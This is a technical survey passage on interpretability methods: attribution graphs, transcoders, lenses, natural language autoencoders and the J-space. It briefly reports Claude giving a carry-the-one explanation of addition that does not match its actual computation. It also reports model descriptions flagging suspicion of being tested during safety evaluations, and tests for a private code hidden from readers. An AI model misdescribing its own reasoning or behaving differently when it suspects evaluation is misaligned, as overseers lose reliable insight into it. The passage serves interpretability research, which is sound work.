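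A probe can miss what a model represents if researchers look for the wrong features. In a model trained to play the board game Othello, researchers first looked for directions that represented "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", and the model appeared not to represent the board linearly. It did, but the directions represented whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. A method that starts without labels doesn't require researchers to guess the features correctly, although it may still fail to find the right ones.

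SAEs remain in wide use in 2026, mainly for this kind of exploration. Google DeepMind itself released a new collection of them, Gemma Scope 2, in late 2025. Barez and colleagues advise treating a dictionary as one of several valid approximate descriptions of a model, rather than as a list of its true features. They recommend relying on a feature only after checking that removing it removes the behaviour, that activating it produces the behaviour, and that it affects nothing else. They stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition.

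An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model but not the computation that produces them. To understand the computation, researchers trace the connections between features, either through the model's own weights or through related tools such as transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Overlap between features also makes these connections harder to interpret. If a later neuron responds to feature A in the pentagon, it also responds to feature B at 0.31 times the strength, so its weights show a connection from B that may serve no purpose.

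*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights and describes them as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general. Any single text activates only a small fraction of the features, so most of these spurious connections have no effect on the model's response to it. Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for tracing a model's response to one text at a time.

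## Tracing how a model reaches one answer: attribution graphs since 2025

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for tracing how a model responds to a single text. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on that text and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

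### A stand-in for the MLPs

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

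Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. Training reduces the prediction error while penalizing active features, much as for an SAE. The largest transcoder for Claude had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer and traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a seven-step path containing only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, and if the model works that way, the shorter graph omits it.

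Ameisen and colleagues tested the transcoder by replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with it. They used texts where the original model had predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. The altered model had the same top prediction only half the time.

They therefore made a corrected copy for each text they wanted to study. They ran the original model on the text and recorded its attention weights, the scaling factors in its layer normalisation, and the gap between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The copy keeps the recorded attention weights and scaling factors fixed, and adds the gaps back as constant error terms. Its output matches the original model's exactly on that one text, but because the corrections force this match, it is not evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

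### From features to a graph

Once the attention weights and scaling factors are fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. Everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition, so the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the routes between them that don't pass through another feature. The contributions to a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

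Suppose a feature that raises the score of "Austin" has a threshold of 2. A Texas feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. A feature for capital cities with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error term contributes −0.3. The sum is 2.9, so the "Austin" feature is active. Without the Texas feature, the sum would be 0.9, so the "Austin" feature would be inactive.

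Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A program estimates how strongly each node influences the output along all paths and removes the weakest nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand. The simple diagrams they publish depend partly on their judgement about which features belong together.

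| Part of the model | What happens to it | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Transcoder features replace them | Whatever the features fail to reproduce, which enters as error terms |
| Attention weights | The copy keeps their values from the original run | Why each head attended where it did |
| Value and output matrices of the heads | The copy uses the originals | How the heads divide the work, since a connection adds up all routes |
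| Layer normalisation | The copy keeps the original scaling factors | How they would change with the input |
| Inactive features | The graph leaves them out | What kept them inactive |

Because the attention weights are fixed, an attribution graph can't explain why a head attends to a particular word, which is a serious limitation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally" as the next word. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this is a step backwards from earlier work, which had explained how the head finds the right word.

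### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out the state first or rely on a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features then combined with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. When they pushed the Dallas features to negative values, the Texas features weakened, the capital features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they did the same to the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

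The researchers then ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found the corresponding features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression tests, because the graph predicted a specific new answer. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced "Sacramento". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut together.

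### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to select a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

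When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also tried suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" while activating a feature for "green", one token at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. The features at the line break also influenced the words leading up to the last one. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like", and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed those earlier words.

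In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made Claude end the next line with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that Claude can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but not that it always does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features or Claude chose some rhymes later.

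### Two routes to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main routes. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 and activate a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes lead to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

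Ameisen and colleagues explain why the last-digit route needs that intermediate "6 and 9" feature. A feature's input before the threshold is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Write it as $f(x, y)$ for the problem $x + y$. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. With a threshold at zero, a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't equal 5. No feature can recognise a general sum in one step, but later features can combine narrower ones.

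Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. When the features for a final 9 were suppressed, it answered 91. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the last digit of the first answer, but the same reasoning predicts 92 for the second. The tests therefore support the existence of two separate routes better than they support any exact account of the arithmetic.

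The "6 and 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. It helped Claude predict the year 1995 in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Training does not require the explanation to match the calculation.

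### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these graphs show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method failed on one prompt in which a user hid a request for malicious code by scrambling its capital letters. Claude refused the request, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

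Features can also be narrower than the behavior a researcher wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a graph of one prompt doesn't show how Claude produces "during" in general.

The intervention tests also have weaknesses. Within the layers where the researchers hold a feature at its new value, its effects on other features automatically match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in Claude's output as the best evidence. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but diverged increasingly in later layers. A single connection in a graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain of connections.

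### Graphs of open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights aren't public, but several groups have applied the method to open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind describe the results. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, linked Dallas to Austin both through features for Texas and directly, as Claude did. Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where clauses end, and changing them altered how it continued ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file".

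Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. Some features promoted larger numbers only after years ending in a number close to 11, while others promoted them after any year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd years, which doesn't help with the task. An earlier study of the same task described a more general mechanism. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features are probably a result of how transcoders are trained.

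They raise the same doubt about addition. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, rather like the small network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup features instead. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not the shape in which a model arranges it, so they may split one curve into many separate features.

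### Counting characters along a curve

Deciding where to break a line of text, a task whose steps don't correspond to words, shows such a curve in detail. Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width. If the limit is 50 characters and a line has reached 42, " tin" still fits because it brings the total to 46, but " aluminum" would bring it to 51. A language model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn those lengths, count the characters in the line and infer the limit from earlier lines.

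Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text well by the third line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which first appeared in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) started from an attribution graph and found ten features for the number of characters so far in the current line. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The researchers then averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay in order along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

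Removing those dimensions made Claude's predictions much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the averages for other counts changed whether Claude broke the line before "aluminum".

A curve lets the model compare the character count with the line width. An attention head compares vectors by taking their dot product. If the count and width were plain numbers, their product would be 2,250 both for 45 characters in a line of 50 and for 15 characters in a line of 150. Suppose instead that each number $n$ is a point on a circle at an angle of $2n$ degrees. A head can rotate all the counts by 10 degrees, so that a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. Their dot product is then 1, the maximum, while 15 and 150 give −0.17. The same rotation gives the maximum for any width when the count is five characters below it.

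Claude's heads do something similar, and the extra dimensions of the real curve help separate neighbouring counts. Several heads use different rotations. One head alone would respond almost equally to 5 and to 17 remaining characters, but their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum of the two can indicate whether the word fits. How Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines remains unknown.

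Understanding the mechanism also led the researchers to an input that causes mistakes. Some of the counting heads attend to the symbols "@@", which mark a new starting point in listings of code changes. Inserting these symbols into the text about aluminum disrupted the model's prediction of the line break, although most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

The LSTM cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in 2015 also tracked position in a line, but with a single number that fell after each character. Nobody tested whether the LSTM used that number. Claude's count lies on a curve in six dimensions, and interventions show that Claude uses it.

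This is a problem for the idea that every feature is a single direction. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count, even though the counts don't lie along a line. The ten features describe the curve well if we know they are neighbouring pieces of it, but someone who found them separately might take them for ten unrelated concepts. The features were still useful for discovery. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

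Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Three directions captured 96.8% of the variation between the averages for different counts, and removing them made the model much less accurate at placing line breaks. The researchers then trained the model to make its curve more like a perfect helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

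But when they patched only the improved helix into the original model, the error was still 12.9. So the training must also have helped through other changes, and the helix is only part of the mechanism. Some models may also lack the skill of breaking lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone doesn't determine how well an open model does it.

### Models trained to be readable

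Attribution graphs describe a stand-in for the model because the original neurons are so hard to interpret. Another approach is to train a model whose own parts are simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

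They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing all activations outside it with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on its task.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects both single and double quotation marks, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has only nine connections, so a person can check each one.

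Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an open-bracket signal over the text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that a readable model can sometimes reveal how less readable ones work.

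Gao and colleagues say that their sparse models, though easier to interpret, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading model. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with additional layers that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on colons in code, showed a weaker effect.

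Sparse models aren't completely readable either. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed MLP weights one at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where each removal mattered. They tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. They found a reliable rule for 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. These rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes.

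*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricted activations instead of weights. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP but lets only 8 be active at a time. Given descriptions of these neurons, a language model could correctly judge whether a neuron was active on new examples 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. Guessing would give 50%. The ordinary model reached that error with MLPs only one eighth as wide.

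The neurons in this model are already readable, so Korznikov and colleagues could use them to check the tools that researchers apply to ordinary models. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one MLP, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. For each neuron's output direction, the closest transcoder feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the SAE. This supports using transcoders for attribution graphs, but even with these numbers supplied, the transcoder's features often only approximated the model's own neurons.

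## Turning activations into words: from the logit lens to natural language autoencoders

Someone studying an attribution graph still has to work out what each feature means. Other methods turn an activation vector directly into words. The first of them, the logit lens, dates from 2020. ("Logit" is another name for the score a model gives a token before softmax.)

### Applying the output step early

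The logit lens applies a transformer's last step, the rescaling and scoring of the residual stream, to a middle layer. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and the matrix $W_U$ has the tokens' output vectors $e_w$ as its rows, the scores are

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The model would produce these scores if the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no training, and it often works because all the layers add to the same stream.

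In one example, *J-Space* (2026) applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15, the lens gave tokens such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

The early readings can be poor because different layers may represent the same thing along different directions. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "been", but a middle layer represents a spider as (0, 2), which later layers turn into (2, 0). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "been" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0, so its top word is wrong.

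The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for such changes. Researchers train a separate conversion for each layer to make its reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the two-entry example, the conversion would learn to swap the entries. But for the prompt about webs, the final prediction is "eight", so the training doesn't reward showing "spider" at earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts like this.

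### Models that answer questions about activations

Both lenses produce only a list of tokens. To get whole sentences, researchers have trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. LatentQA is one such method, and researchers later called the trained models activation oracles. The researcher puts an activation into the oracle's input in place of a word and asks, for example, what language the other model was reading.

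Training an oracle this way requires questions with known answers. Researchers get them by choosing the text that produces the activation. For instance, if a user in that text asks for a paradox about quantum mechanics, researchers know the right answer to a question about the conversation's topic. But nobody knows the right answers for the activations that researchers most want to understand, so they have to hope that the oracle's skill carries over to those.

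In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles of this kind and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers. A question can make this worse by suggesting an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian could say "yes" because that sounds plausible, without getting the answer from the activation.

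### Describing an activation, then rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder can be trained without being given correct answers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but has a written description in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

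Training reduces the average squared error of the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the vector that the reconstructor $AR$ produces from $z$. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small error.

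Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The vector $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar{h}$ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

The loss does not require the description to be readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 listed what a language model would need to notice in a text to predict the next word. This brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and training on the reconstruction error then raised it to 0.6–0.8. In some early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

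### From a rabbit to a mouse

The researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit, as the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had. To test whether this mattered, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors. Subtracting the original from the edited one gave a difference $\Delta$, which they added to the model's own activation at the line break:

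$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. When $\alpha$ was large enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

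In this test, the edited description contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply promote that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector at a single token, Claude gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. The edit didn't name the answer, so the description had probably captured something that affected Claude's choice. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

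The method has also helped explain behaviour that nobody had understood. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, which suggested the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

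### Why a good reconstruction can contain a false sentence

Descriptions often include details not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations. The share of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the reconstructions got much better.

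This can happen because the loss scores the whole description by the vector reconstructed from it. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), and the reconstructor turns "a text about Korean history" into (2, 4), for a squared error of 1. Adding the name of a king who isn't in the text might move the reconstruction to (2.5, 4), because the name suggests court politics, which the text does discuss. The error falls to 0.25, so training favours including the false sentence. The reconstructor can also ignore a false sentence, in which case including it doesn't change the error.

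Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted statements one at a time to see how much each contributed. Deleting true statements increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single statement was true. Deleting false statements related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated false ones.

The two models could also develop a private code in which words no longer have their ordinary meanings. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code. But these tests can't rule out that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, draws inferences from the activation that the original model never made.

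Readers can't check a statement like "the model suspects a test" against the text, as they can with statements about the text itself. The researchers therefore looked at whether such statements became more common where expected. They appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions and more often in many safety and capability tests. Rewriting test questions to sound more natural made them less common or left them unchanged. This supports using the descriptions to compare conditions, but it doesn't establish that any one description is right. The researchers advise reading for themes and trusting a statement more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

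### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, goes back to lists of tokens but ties them more closely to what the model does. For each layer, it uses a matrix of average effects:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. It gives the change in each entry of the final vector at position $t'$ for a tiny change in each entry of layer $\ell$'s vector at position $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The lens then applies the usual output step:

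$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the same as the logit lens. In the two-entry example, $J_\ell$ would swap the entries, turning (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the lens would correctly output "spider".

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. Suppose that in each of a hundred prompts, a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" with a slope of 1. In the one prompt that asks about legs, the push also raises the score of "eight" with a slope of 1. The average slope is 1 for "spider" and 0.01 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

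The output is a ranked list of tokens for each position and layer. On average across many contexts, the activation makes the model more likely to produce the tokens near the top, either next or later in the text. On the Gemma prompt, the Jacobian lens in *J-Space* had "spiders" at the top in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed anything about spiders. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lists for Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

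Gurnee and colleagues tested such readings by swapping two concepts. They measured how much of an activation lay along the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then gave 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

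These results could be misleading if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that Claude represents the intermediate concept and then uses it to compute the answer.

### How small the J-space is

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream. Together these directions can cover the whole stream, so they don't pick out a particular part of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all the vectors that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few lens directions, usually at most 25. It contains the combinations of words that the model is disposed to output.

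They chose 25 because about that many directions were active at once in the middle layers. After 25, adding another lens direction improved the reconstruction of an activation less than adding a random direction did. The active directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what random directions could explain. As *J-Space* points out, this doesn't mean that the active directions take up 10% of the dimensions or hold 10% of the information.

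This small part has a large effect on what the model says. The researchers recorded the average activation for a concept such as a sport and split it into a J-space part, with only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They told Claude to think of an item in some category and then name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two items put the new item among the five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, with both changes scaled to the same size. Some advantage is expected here, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. More surprisingly, swapping the J-space parts of unstated steps redirected the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainders.

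The line-length task shows how much can happen outside the J-space. The researchers gave Claude the same passage with three different requests. In each case, they also exchanged any lens directions for numbers in the forties for those in the sixties:

| Request | Numbers in the lens readings | Normal response | Response after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Unchanged |
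| Give the length of a line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Across 11 passages, the count influenced line breaks without appearing in the J-space, but it did appear when the question required Claude to state it or reason with it. A model can therefore have information, and even use it, when a J-space reading doesn't show it.

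### What a model can do without it

To suppress the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens that the model was about to produce, since removing those would prevent it from giving its answer. When they did this over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell from near-perfect to almost zero.

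| Little affected | Fell well below the unaltered Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unstated step |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Trivia questions without answer choices |
| Judging sentiment | Translation and summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and simple ciphers |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

The model still wrote fluently and predicted most words in ordinary text as before. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out the steps, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, Claude can still recall simple facts without its J-space but loses its "higher-order cognitive functions". The trivia results suggest that this division is too simple, since those questions also ask for facts.

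### What the lens misses

The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect the two. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words. Even in the middle layers, they can't make sense of some lists.

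*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects comments that Anthropic requested from outside experts. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also tried to repeat the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Building the lens took only 25 short prompts instead of 1,000. It revealed the expected concepts in tests with several languages and with misspelt words, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

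On questions with an unstated step, swapping the answers in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. Nanda suggests the questions were too easy. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction and get "Paris" without first identifying France. The timing of the swaps in Claude is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but not for Qwen.

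The Qwen experiments also show how much the readings depend on the vocabulary. Chinese tokens can express longer phrases, and one meaning "what does it mean" often appeared in the readings of ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry. When Nanda's group steered against this and similar tokens, Qwen recognised the puns and poems less often. An English vocabulary may have no single token for such a state, even if the model represents it.

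### How far the workspace comparison holds

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory about the human brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run separately, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. People can then report that information and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, find many parallels in the J-space. It holds little at a time, supports verbal reports, and makes the same concept available for different tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", Claude changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across a wider set of such tests, however, the swaps worked in only 76 of 192 cases, rising to 101 when the swap was made at double strength.

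Dehaene and Naccache wanted more evidence that information enters the J-space in an all-or-none way, as it does in the brain according to their theory. After their first draft, Gurnee and colleagues added a test that blended the embeddings of two countries. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they switched sharply to one country or the other.

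The two neuroscientists also noted that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. But many of the 25 are near-synonyms or parts of one idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study how theories of consciousness apply to AI, accept that some of Claude's representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They see signs, but not proof, that these form a single connected system with shared rules for what enters it. The lens picks out directions with large effects on later words, but they could have those effects for different reasons. The full theory also requires separate specialised modules that the workspace connects, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim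 to have found any. Nanda accepts that the lens gives partial access to a kind of working memory but takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain.

Dehaene and Naccache also point to a physical difference. Their theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its directions use the same units that carry the rest of the model's information.

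## Whether single neurons can be read after all: the dispute of 2026

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the Jacobian lens all describe a model using directions that researchers calculate separately. Researchers built such tools largely because they found the model's own neurons too hard to read. In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons, and some argued that researchers had given up on them too early.

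### Scoring an explanation

The low opinion of neurons came partly from a large experiment in 2023. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. In such experiments, one language model reads texts that activate a neuron and writes a short description. Another language model, the simulator, is given only the description and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The description scores well if the predictions are close to the real activations.

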